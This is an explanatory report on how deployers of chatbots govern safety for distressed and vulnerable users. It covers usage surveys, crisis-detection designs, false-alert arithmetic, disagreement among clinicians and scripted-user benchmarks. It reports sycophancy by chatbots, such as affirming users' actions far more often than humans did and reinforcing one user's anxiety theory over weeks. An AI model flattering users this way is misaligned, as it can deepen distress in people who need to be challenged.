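# Safety governance for chatbots used by distressed or vulnerable people

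## Chatbots, distressed users and the decisions a deployer faces

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. People use them for everyday tasks such as drafting emails or planning dinner, but also tell them about grief, abuse, panic and thoughts of suicide. The deployer, meaning whoever offers the chatbot to the public (such as a technology company, health service or university), therefore has to decide how to notice that a user is in danger, what to do then, and whether to keep the service running at all. Safety governance means the rules, controls and people behind those decisions.

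The first chatbot, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum developed in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist. Later mental health chatbots mostly delivered prewritten text, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). A careful author could make that text reasonably safe, but a language model writes each reply as it is needed, so nobody can read all the replies before release.

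### Three kinds of chatbot, and why distressed people reach all of them

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini will take on almost any task. Purpose-built chatbots such as Wysa are designed to support mental health or wellbeing, often through structured exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on habits of thought and action. Companion chatbots such as Replika offer a continuing personal relationship, with open-ended talk and a memory of earlier conversations. Gilbert (2026), in *Unequal benefits, unequal harms*, a discussion paper for the UK charity Centre for Mental Health, makes similar distinctions but points out how much these categories overlap. Wysa offers therapy and also serves as a companion. ChatGPT's makers did not design it for mental health, but people increasingly use it for that purpose.

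People in distress come to each kind of chatbot differently. A lonely person may seek out a companion because it offers a relationship, and someone on a waiting list may look for a therapy app or get one from a clinic. But most use the general-purpose chatbot already on their phone. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports a poll of 2,000 UK adults in which 66% of those who had used a chatbot for their mental health had used a general-purpose one and 29% a specialist one. A deployer therefore cannot avoid having distressed users by declaring that its product is for something else.

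The type of chatbot does affect how much the deployer can control. The makers of a purpose-built chatbot can restrict its topics, check its training material with clinicians and put human reviewers in place from the start. But across 21 purpose-built systems, Olisaeloka and colleagues found mostly underdeveloped procedures for referring people in crisis and little systematic tracking of harm.

### How many people seek emotional support from AI

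Published figures for how many adults use chatbots for emotional support or related purposes run from one in ten to more than six in ten, largely because pollsters count different things. The lowest figure comes from a narrow question in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, in which one in ten said they used chatbots for emotional support. Among adults under 30 it was one in five, according to Pew's chart of the same survey. KFF, a US health policy organisation, asked about use of chatbots for mental health information over the past year and found 16% (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). An Elon University poll reported by Newsday found 27%, but its category also included entertainment and romantic chat.

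British figures are higher. Mental Health UK's poll put use for mental health or wellbeing at 37%. The government's AI Security Institute, in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, found that 33% of 2,028 UK participants had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, though only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The highest figure comes from a survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries by the insurer AXA and the pollster Ipsos, in which more than six in ten sought mental health advice from AI, Euronews (2026) reported. Pew's figure of one in ten is probably the safest minimum estimate for the United States, and it amounts to more than 25 million adults.

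Use is higher among young people, who often tell nobody about it. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had sought advice from a chatbot when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier and about the same as the share who had professional counselling. Of those users, 63% had told nobody. In Britain, BACP, the professional body for counsellors, found that 46% of people aged 16 to 24 had used AI instead of speaking to a real person about their mental health.

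A deployer needs to know who its users are, not just how they behave on average, and distressed people appear to be over-represented among those who use chatbots for emotional support. In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, a study of 584 adults who already used generative AI, 29.3% used it for emotional support or coping advice, rising to 47.0% among those in severe distress. Ueda (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, surveyed 1,805 US adults aged 18 to 49 from a commercial panel that was not nationally representative. People who reported suicidal thoughts in the past year had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users of AI for mental health, after adjustment for age, income and other factors. Neither study can establish whether distress leads to use or use worsens distress, but in either case the heaviest users of chatbots for mental health are more likely than average to be at risk.

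### Who is vulnerable, and when

Here, a vulnerable user is someone especially likely to be hurt by a bad reply or a missed warning sign. This includes people with suicidal thoughts and minors. Age limits do not keep minors out. The most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports that nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used one. People in psychosis lose touch with shared reality, and people in mania have such elevated mood and energy that their judgement fails. A reply that goes along with a delusion or a reckless plan can make either condition worse. Diet advice that is harmless to most people can feed an eating disorder. Isolated users may have nobody else who would notice a change in them.

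The list cannot be complete. In Mind's *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026), a woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder explains that she gets trapped in loops of thought when a chatbot ends its replies with another question, which most users would consider polite.

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead, and active when they think about killing themselves, with or without a plan. Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die, often to relieve unbearable feelings. It calls for different help than suicidal ideation does, but a history of it is one of the more reliable signs of later suicide risk. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, describes a range that continues from active ideation to planning, intent, preparation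 and attempt. People move along this range in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation.

A question at sign-up or a label on an account gives little protection, because a user's state can change during a conversation. Someone who opened the chat to ask about a late rent payment may be saying an hour later that there is no point in going on. Trained staff also struggle to judge risk, even with the patient in front of them. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a review of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact. A chatbot usually has less information than staff do, since past behaviour is the strongest predictor and most systems have no record of it.

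### What it means for a detector to be accurate

Crisis detection is the automated identification of messages or conversations that suggest a person may be in danger. Its accuracy needs at least two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real crises that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of non-crises that it correctly leaves alone. Prevalence, the share of people (or messages, or conversations) in which a crisis is present over a stated period, describes the users and has nothing to do with the detector. Suppose 100 people use a service in a week and 10 of them are in crisis:

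| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Sensitivity is 80% (8 out of 10), specificity is 90% (81 out of 90), and prevalence is 10% (10 out of 100). The detector has missed the two people in the lower left cell, who are in danger, and the nine in the upper middle cell will get a crisis message they don't need. Setting the detector to flag on weaker evidence reduces the number of people missed but increases the number who get an unneeded message.

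A prevalence figure means little without its time period and definition. In Ueda's sample, 18.2% reported suicidal ideation over a year, while OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. These figures do not conflict, because they measure different things in different groups over different periods.

### Three decisions that can fail separately

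A deployer has three decisions to make, and getting two right does not make up for getting the third wrong. The first is what to detect. The deployer may look only for active suicidal ideation, or also for passive ideation, self-injury, delusions and signs of abuse, and it may examine single messages or whole conversations. The second is how to respond. It may carry on with care, or it may escalate, which means going beyond the ordinary conversation by showing a helpline, passing the conversation to a trained reviewer or contacting someone outside. The third is whether to keep the service running for everyone, only for some users, or not at all.

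A chatbot's crisis response can't help a user whose distress doesn't trigger it. Peart and colleagues worked with three community mental health support workers to write scenarios in which a user drops five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse into a chat about everyday tasks. When all five hints arrived in one message, four of the six models tested (DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.3) replied as the support workers thought they should in 26–59% of conversations. When the same hints were spread over the chat, the figure fell to 3–6%. Two Claude models did much better, at 68–97% when the hints came in one message and 59–87% when they were spread out.

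If detection works, the software may end the chat and display a telephone number. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting someone off this way may itself be harmful. Some people avoid helplines because they fear the police or an involuntary hospital stay. A number also offers much less than a safety plan, the written list of warning signs, coping steps and contacts that a clinician and patient draw up together. Clinicians prefer a "warm handoff", in which one helper brings the person directly to the next. The primer cites research on adolescents with depression and anxiety that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals.

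A deployer's decision to keep a chatbot running can go wrong even when there is no crisis to detect. Gilbert describes asking ChatGPT whether his symptoms might come from cutting down an anti-anxiety medicine. The answers helped, but over some weeks he returned more and more for reassurance, and the replies began to reinforce his theory about eye movements and anxiety. When he showed them to his therapist, the therapist told him to stop at once. Nothing in his account is an emergency that a suicide detector should flag. Someone would have to monitor how use develops over weeks to catch this pattern, and be willing to change the product.

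Closing a service can also harm its users. The AI Security Institute found that negative posts in a Reddit community for the companion app Character.AI spiked whenever the app went down, and some described symptoms of withdrawal. In Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, a small survey of 353 people, 74% said they would have someone else to talk to if they lost the chatbot, and 17% said they would have no one.

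### The case for deploying and the case against

The best argument for deployment is the shortage of other care. Peart and colleagues cite figures showing that fewer than half of people in England with symptoms of a common mental health condition reported receiving medication or therapy, that an estimated 1.7 million people there were on waiting lists in 2025, and that 157 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that up to 85% of people with a mental disorder in low- and middle-income countries get no care. A chatbot is available at any hour and costs little or nothing. Among Americans who had used AI for health information, KFF found that 65% named speed as a major reason and 19% named the cost of seeing a professional.

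Some people also find it easier to confide in a machine. In one experiment that Peart and colleagues describe, participants in a clinical screening interview with an on-screen virtual human reported less fear of disclosing, and showed sadness more intensely, when they believed no person was operating it. Men seek help less often than women, but in Mental Health UK's poll they were more likely to use chatbots (42% against 33%). Disclosure to a machine is most useful when it leads to contact with a person, but often it does not. In KFF's poll, 58% of those who asked AI about mental health did not follow up with a professional.

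One reason not to deploy a chatbot is that its output is unpredictable. A language model can state falsehoods fluently, and testing cannot cover everything a desperate user might type. Its replies also tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree too much. Peart and colleagues cite a comparison in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, including when users described deceiving others. A good therapist comforts people but also challenges them, and someone convinced of being a burden to everyone needs the challenge at least as much as the comfort. Users' own ratings are hard to interpret because people like being agreed with. RAND's researchers warn that the 92% of young users who called the advice helpful may have been responding to flattery.

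Clinicians take on a duty of care, with enforceable rules about when they must act. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that AI systems have no equivalent, and lawsuits over users' deaths are still testing what duties their makers have. A user may therefore get something that feels like therapy without anyone being obliged to notice if it is going badly.

In Mental Health UK's poll, 20% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health said this had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide and 9% said chatbot use had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Subtracting the harms from the benefits would be a mistake, because the figures are self-reported, there was no comparison group, and helping one person avoid a crisis does not make up for causing one in someone else.

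How much a chatbot benefits a user depends largely on what help they would otherwise have had. In Mind's survey, 60% of people who had used chatbots for their mental health had done so instead of formal support such as talking therapy. The most common reason was that they preferred AI (31%), while 18% were unable to get formal support. Even a mediocre chatbot may be an improvement for someone with no other help, provided it does no harm, but it has to be compared with a therapist if the user would otherwise have seen one. A deployer who justifies a service by the shortage of care needs to know how many of its users would otherwise have had no help.

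## How automated crisis detection works and why most alerts can be false

Popular chatbots have too many conversations for people to review them all, so deployers rely mostly on software to detect crises. This software usually has several parts, some of which run during the conversation and others afterwards. Each part misses different things, so how the deployer combines them affects which crises go unnoticed. When few users are in crisis, even a very accurate detector will mostly flag people who are in no danger.

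### From a message to an alert

Slingshot AI, the New York company that makes the purpose-built chatbot Ash, has published the design of its safeguards. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Slingshot staff, describes two systems that run side by side.

One detector is the language model that talks to the user. Slingshot trained it on psychotherapy data with identifying details removed, then on examples annotated by experts, to recognise suicidal thoughts and self-injury and offer a crisis line when the risk was high enough. This model can use the earlier conversation and keep talking about the problem instead of just displaying a phone number. But if it misreads the user, its reply will also be wrong.

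The other system is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It processes the user's messages without access to the conversational model's replies or internal state, so a misreading by that model can't affect the classifier. The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, tuned for high sensitivity (or "recall"), flags anything that might be relevant. A slower language model then checks the flagged messages and discards the false alarms. Running the more expensive model on only a small share of messages saves time and money.

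When the slower model confirms a suicide risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and direct ways to reach human support. Ash also enters a "risk mitigation mode", which monitors its replies more closely for safety. The mode lasts for five conversational turns or until the session ends, whichever comes first. This limit means that a user who mentioned suicide once doesn't have to talk to a restricted chatbot indefinitely. But the danger can last longer than that, so the classifier has to keep working after the mode ends.

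Since only the classifier controls the banner, the banner can appear next to an ordinary reply. Someone who describes a suicide attempt from years ago may see a helpline number while Ash continues to discuss it. The conversational model can also respond to a crisis that the classifier misses. One user had explained a private code for different levels of risk, and later messages in that code did not trigger the classifier, but the model recognised the code and gave crisis resources. In Slingshot's audit of real conversations, the model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier had missed, which is a good argument for having both.

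Detection can also change the chatbot's reply. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from Sword Health. Like Ash's, it begins with a quick classifier and a slower check for metaphor, exaggeration and accounts of past events. If the check confirms a risk, the software gives the conversational model a written safety protocol to follow in its next reply. In simulated conversations, this raised the estimated probability that psychologists would judge the escalation proper from 63% to 89% for GPT-5-chat, and from 28% to 88% for the open model Qwen3.5-27B. OpenAI sends some sensitive conversations to a different model that it considers safer, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

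A further check takes place after the conversation ends. Slingshot ran an LLM judge, a language model that grades conversations against a written standard, four times on each transcript in a sample. Psychologists then read the transcripts that the judge had flagged and the live classifier had not. The judge can use the whole conversation and does not have to be fast, but its results come too late to change the replies. The researchers also could not have contacted anyone, because the transcripts did not identify users. This kind of review helps only later users, by finding faults in the system.

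An alert can help the person who wrote the message only if staff see it and know whom to contact. The US telehealth company Cerebral met both conditions when it built a detector for messages that patients send to their clinicians. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software posted each flagged message to a channel for crisis specialists, with a link to the patient's record. Specialists assessed messages in a daily median of 8 to 13 minutes, down from an average of over nine hours before the system was introduced. Staff also kept reviewing the messages that the software had not flagged. A deployer with anonymous users and no crisis team can't copy this arrangement, however good its classifier is.

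### Keywords, embeddings and language models

The oldest way to detect a crisis is to search messages for words and phrases on a list. This is fast and cheap, and anyone can inspect the list. Cerebral used this method as its first stage. Its definition of a crisis included suicidal ideation, self-injury, domestic violence and thoughts of killing someone else. In October 2022, the search flagged 9,795 of 102,471 messages and caught 99.3% of the crises, but only 5.7% of the flagged messages were crises. It missed four crises because the list lacked their wording, such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". Clinicians can add phrases, but each addition will probably flag more harmless messages too.

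Cerebral's second stage was logistic regression, a statistical method that weighs features of a text to produce a probability. With both stages, 66% of alerts were real crises and sensitivity was still 97.5%. The simple list was useful because this more discriminating stage then filtered its alerts.

Ash's fast filter uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The filter can therefore catch paraphrases that no keyword list contains. Slingshot trained its classifier system on real use of the app instead of examples that developers had made up, which should help it recognize unusual phrasing. But a sentence about wanting to die may get similar numbers to one about a friend who wanted to die, or about no longer wanting to die, so the filter may confuse them.

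A large language model can handle such distinctions because developers can explain them in its instructions and supply the earlier conversation. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested such a filter from Verily, a health technology company that employs most of the team. On 1,800 simulated messages, the filter had a sensitivity of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%. On the same messages, OpenAI's general content-moderation model had a sensitivity of only 41.9% and a specificity of 99.9%. Much of the sensitivity gap reflects the products' different purposes, since the general moderation tools did not cover all of Verily's categories, which included neglect and psychosis.

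The drawbacks of language models are cost, delay and sensitivity to how their instructions are worded. In one experiment on conversations from a deployed mental health chatbot, researchers gave a single model five sets of instructions, each telling it to flag a crisis on weaker evidence than the last. The share of crises it missed fell from 87% to zero, while false alerts rose. A buyer therefore learns very little from being told that a service "uses an LLM classifier".

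These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because each comes from different data. In the Verily set, 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright. Real users often hint, and Peart and colleagues' tests showed how easily chatbots overlook hints that are spread over a conversation. Context helps a system detect risk, but the system may still miss individual turns or raise an alert late. Sword Health's system, which takes earlier turns into account, had a sensitivity of 92% for whole conversations but only 57% for individual turns. In about a fifth of the unsafe conversations, it raised its first alert two or more turns after the point where the psychologists thought the risk had appeared.

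### Why an accurate detector raises mostly false alerts

For the people who handle alerts, the most useful measure is positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be real crises. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The top of the fraction counts true alerts. The bottom adds the false ones, which come from the much larger group of people who are not in crisis. Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users, of whom 0.15% are in crisis, and its detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%:

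| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,410 alerts, 1,425 are true, so the positive predictive value is about 12%. The detector produces seven false alerts for every true one, even though it classifies 99% of users correctly. If 13% of the million users were in crisis, the same detector would produce 123,500 true alerts and 8,700 false ones, and its positive predictive value would be 93%.

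The two prevalences measure different things. The 0.15% is OpenAI's weekly estimate for ChatGPT and counts only explicit signs. A deployer might get a figure like 13% by directly asking people in a mental health programme whether they have had suicidal thoughts. That figure covers milder states, a more distressed group and people who would never have raised the subject. So a developer can't apply a predictive value from a clinic to a general-purpose chatbot.

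Even with perfect sensitivity, the detector in the table would increase its positive predictive value only from 12% to 13%. Raising its specificity from 99% to 99.9% would increase that value to 59%, but developers find it hard to measure specificity that precisely. Verily's figure of 99.2% is based on seven mistakes in 900 harmless messages, and specificity fell to 85.9% on a second set of messages, written by people. If 2% of messages were crises, this drop would lower positive predictive value from about 72% to about 12%. Nelson and colleagues conclude that false alarms rule out fully autonomous use and that people have to review the alerts.

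The share of false alerts also depends on what the developer counts. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent, and at that rate fewer than 5% of alerts from the detector in the table would be correct. A specificity of 99% per message is also much worse than 99% per user, because someone who sends 50 harmless messages in a week would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alert if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since one person's way of writing may set off the detector repeatedly or never. Anyone quoting a specificity should still say whether it refers to messages, conversations or users.

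Real conversations show the same effect. When clinicians reviewed 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations without knowing the LLM judge's results, they found signs of suicidal ideation or self-injury in six (1.0%). The judge had flagged all six, along with five others, so its specificity was 99.2% but its positive predictive value was only 55%. Its sensitivity of 100% is very uncertain because it is based on six cases, and Stamatis and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval that starts at 54%.

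False alerts take up reviewers' time. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alert, the 11,410 alerts in the table take about 1,900 hours a week, which is full-time work for 48 people at 40 hours each. That excludes holidays, training, supervision and the extra staff needed to cover nights. The reviewers would also find nothing wrong in seven cases out of eight, which makes it harder to stay attentive to the real ones.

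### What a second check gains and loses

The usual remedy is to put a verifier after the first detector, as Slingshot, Sword Health and Cerebral do. If the verifier keeps 95% of the true alerts and passes 5% of the false ones, about 1,354 true alerts and 499 false ones remain. Positive predictive value rises from 12% to about 73%, and the number of reviewers needed falls from 48 to eight.

Adding the second stage also means missing more crises. The system now detects a person in danger only if both stages flag them, so overall sensitivity is 95% × 95%, or about 90%. The number of people missed each week rises from 75 to 146. Most deployers would probably accept that, because reviewers who are swamped with false alerts will miss people too. But they should compare the two designs by counting the people missed, since positive predictive value can improve even when that number rises.

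The 5% assumption is also optimistic, because the harmless messages that reach a verifier are those the first stage wrongly flagged, and these are harder than average to classify. Cerebral's developers first tested their model on messages from the week before a known crisis, where its specificity was 12%. In live use, its specificity was 97% on messages flagged by the phrase list. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the harmless messages in the early test, which were unusually hard to tell from real crises. Developers should test a verifier on the messages the first stage passes to it.

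Combining tests helps less when the tests are weak. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* examined an emergency department serving American Indian communities, where staff asked patients about suicide risk and a statistical model also scored them. The aim was to identify patients who would later attempt or die by suicide. Compared with screening alone, requiring both a positive screen and a positive score raised positive predictive value from 2.2% to 5.0% but lowered sensitivity from 17.8% to 12.9%. Requiring only one positive result raised sensitivity to 79.5%, with a specificity of 74.2%.

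### Detecting suicidal thoughts and predicting suicide

The emergency department was trying to predict what patients would do in the following weeks or years, which is harder than crisis detection. A crisis detector looks for thoughts that a person has expressed, and a clinician can read the message and say whether the detector was right. What people express can differ from what they later do. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) points out that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when asked. Many more people have suicidal thoughts than die by suicide.

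The latest meta-analysis of machine-learning suicide prediction, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025), combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms mostly used health records and registers to predict suicide or self-harm that led to hospital treatment. Pooled sensitivity was between 45% and 82%, and specificity between 91% and 95%. The highest sensitivity came from studies that selected people who had harmed themselves and compared them with people who had not, a design that tends to overstate a test's accuracy. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, sensitivity was about 46%, so the algorithms classed as low risk more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide.

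Positive predictive value was 6% for suicide and about 17% for self-harm. The likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-alert rate, helps explain these values. An alert multiplies the odds that the condition is present by this ratio. The hypothetical detector above has a likelihood ratio of 95, while the pooled figures for prediction were between 6.5 and 9.9. With a ratio of 10, positive predictive value would be 0.1% for suicide in the general population over a year, 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm, and 66% for repeated self-harm in that same group.

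Spittal and colleagues conclude that these algorithms are too inaccurate either to screen people or to decide who gets intensive treatment. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, so the algorithms' true performance may be worse. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* describes an earlier review of 17 prediction models, most of which had positive predictive values of 1% or less for suicide death. Results for non-suicidal self-injury look somewhat better. Wen, Luo and Wang (2026) combined 12 studies in *Can machine learning predict non-suicidal self-injury?* and found that the best type of model would rank a person who self-injures above one who does not about 83% of the time. However, when few people are affected, ranking pairs correctly is much easier than producing reliable alerts.

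None of this research tested chatbots. A chatbot might detect things a medical record lacks, such as a change of mood during the evening. But it would be predicting the same rare events, usually without the person's history, and nobody has shown that it can do better. A deployer can reasonably treat an alert as a reason to respond to what someone has just said, but has no good basis for giving users a lasting "high risk" or "low risk" label. The absence of an alert does not mean that a user is safe. For people treated in hospital for self-harm, Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing every patient's needs instead of sorting them by predicted risk.

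### When clinicians disagree about what a crisis is

Measuring sensitivity and specificity requires knowing which cases are real. In crisis detection, what developers call the "ground truth" consists of clinicians' opinions, and how well these agree depends on the material and the question. Two clinicians labelling Verily's mostly explicit messages reached a kappa of 0.99, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two raters sorted 94 more varied items into seven categories with a kappa of 0.79. Their kappa on the question of crisis resources was 0.59.

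Clinicians agree even less on what makes a good reply. OpenAI's experts reached the same verdict on 71–77% of the responses they rated. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Vasan, Djordjevic and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated chatbot replies using shared instructions. Their reliability was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and they disagreed most on the items most important for safety. Stanford University (2026) describes three approaches behind such disagreements. Some clinicians put safety first, some care most about keeping the person engaged, and others judge a reply by its cultural setting, so averaging their scores would produce a standard that none of them holds.

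A live detector also has to identify when a crisis begins, and experts do not always agree on this. Areias and colleagues had five psychologists mark the turn at which risk first appeared in simulated conversations. Where more than one of them found a risk, they chose the same turn in 61% of cases and were more than one turn apart in 25%. This disagreement may account for part of the system's low sensitivity for individual turns, since a detector can hardly match a starting point that experts place differently.

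The rule for combining reviewers' labels can change the measured results as much as a new model would. Areias and colleagues first counted a conversation as risky if at least one psychologist labeled it so, and 84% of the system's alerts about harm to others counted as correct. When they required a majority, only 55% of the same alerts did. Results for self-harm barely changed, which suggests that the psychologists agreed much more about what counts as self-harm risk.

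Some of a detector's apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* tested a model on text-based counselling sessions. The model missed 38% of the sessions labelled as higher risk and flagged 7% of the others, but a manual check found signs of risk in many of these supposedly false alerts. In the experiment with five sets of instructions, five clinical experts had labelled the 200 conversation segments, and the model's errors fell mainly where the experts disagreed with each other. However, a segment that experts disagree about may still come from a person in danger.

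Labeling errors are especially damaging when the event is rare. If clinicians wrongly mark just 0.5% of harmless users as being in crisis, a million users with a true prevalence of 0.15% will produce about 5,000 mistaken labels and at most 1,500 correct ones. A perfect detector would appear to miss most crises when scored against those labels. Having several clinicians review each positive label reduces the problem, and developers can also check whether their conclusions hold when they use a different rater's labels. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* did this with the second rater's labels. Some figures moved by up to 9.8 percentage points, but no conclusion changed direction.

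### Choosing when to escalate

A detector that produces a probability still needs a threshold above which the service escalates. Let *p* be the probability that the user is in crisis. If the service escalates, it risks a false alert, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alert. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × the cost of a miss. Escalating is the better choice when

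*p* > cost of a false alert ÷ (cost of a false alert + cost of a miss)

The threshold is 50% if a miss is as bad as a false alert, and 10% if a miss is nine times as bad. Cerebral's team set theirs at 1%, which under this rule treats a miss as 99 times as bad. A low positive predictive value can therefore be acceptable. If a miss is more than seven times as bad as a false alert, sending seven false alerts for each true one is better than sending none, although the alerts with the lowest predicted risk may still not be worth sending.

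Experiments cannot determine the ratio, because setting it means weighing different kinds of harm to different people. A missed crisis may end in a death. A false alert may only irritate the user, or it may teach them that being honest about dark thoughts triggers a scripted response, so they say nothing next time. Clinicians can help estimate how often each of these happens. How much each should count is a value judgement, and leaving the threshold at an engineer's default setting hides who made that judgement.

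The threshold should also differ between actions. Suppose that a missed crisis does 200 units of harm, an unneeded helpline banner does 1, and an unneeded welfare check (a visit by police or a crisis team) does 50. If either action would prevent the same harm, the service should show the banner when the probability of a crisis is above about 0.5%, but request a visit only when it is above 20%. Using one threshold for both would lead to either too few banners or far too many visits.

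All this assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. For example, about one in ten messages with a score of 10% should be a crisis. Nearly a third of the messages Cerebral used to train its model were crises, compared with 0.55% in live use, and the live model overestimated the risk for scores between 10% and 50%. Many language-model classifiers answer only yes or no. Their threshold depends on the wording of their instructions, so a small edit can shift it without anyone recording the change.

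Staffing may determine how many flags a conversation needs before a human reviews it. In Slingshot's first audit of Ash, an LLM judge ran four times on each conversation, and psychologists reviewed those that the judge flagged at least once but the live classifier had not flagged. Three months later, the company raised the minimum to three flags because its clinicians could not keep up with the false ones. It had some evidence that this was safe, since none of the 318 conversations flagged only once or twice in the first audit had turned out to be a crisis that the whole system missed. A deployer that raises its threshold to save work without such evidence is accepting more missed crises. The alternative is to hire more reviewers or admit fewer users.

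## Tests with scripted prompts and simulated users

A threshold determines when a service reacts, but the reaction may still be poor. Researchers can check this before anyone's safety depends on it by writing or generating the user's side of a conversation, recording the chatbot's replies and grading them. They can study rare situations as often as they like, and nobody gets hurt when the chatbot fails. The drawback is that no real person in distress takes part.

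### How researchers build the tests

The simplest test is to send a chatbot one message and grade its reply. Human raters usually check whether the reply contains certain elements, such as empathy or a crisis line's number, according to the review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. Such tests are quick to run and easy to repeat. But the user has to reveal everything at once, and the chatbot never gets an answer to any question it asks.

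In a scripted dialogue, researchers write several user messages in advance and send the same ones to every model, so they can compare the replies directly. The script can't adapt to those replies. If a chatbot asks whether the user is safe, the next message may not answer the question.

Researchers use a second language model to simulate a user who adapts to the chatbot's replies. The US mental health company Spring Health built its benchmark VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) this way. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes ten personas written by clinicians, each with a background, a way of talking and an assigned level of suicide risk. Because a chatbot's replies vary, a language model plays each persona in five separate conversations. An LLM judge then grades the transcripts. Assigning the risk level gives researchers a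 right answer they know beforehand, which they rarely have with real users.

Clinicians can also take part in these tests. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* reports that the company Mpathic tested chatbots in 300 suicide-related role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 licensed clinicians.

Tests also need criteria for judging replies. VERA-MH rates every conversation on the same five questions: whether the chatbot detected the risk, confirmed it by asking, guided the user to human care, kept the conversation supportive and respected the limits of an AI. The worst thing the chatbot did determines its rating on each question, however good its other replies were.

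DistressBench, a benchmark from the AI data company Scale AI, has separate criteria for each conversation. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026), in *DistressBench*, had clinicians and crisis counsellors write the user's messages. A language model drafted most of the criteria, and the clinicians then reworded 88.5% of them, added many of their own and gave each a weight from 1 to 20. A reply's score is

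score = total weight of the criteria it meets ÷ total weight of all the criteria for that conversation

VERA-MH's approach makes conversations easier to compare, while DistressBench's can take account of what a particular user needs.

### The single-prompt tests of 2025

Most early evidence came from single messages. In one test that Peart and colleagues describe, researchers asked several models 30 hypothetical questions about suicide, with different levels of risk. The models consistently avoided direct answers to the riskiest questions, but did not become steadily more cautious as the risk rose. In another test, models replied inappropriately to at least 20% of short case descriptions on average, compared with 7% for 16 human therapists.

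*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reports the worst result, that none of the 29 commercial chatbots tested met the criteria for an adequate response to suicide risk. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that most of the chatbots in what appears to be the same study offered emergency resources, but often got the details wrong. Both accounts can be right, since a chatbot that gives a wrong number has offered a resource without responding adequately. The score of zero therefore depends heavily on how the researchers defined an adequate response.

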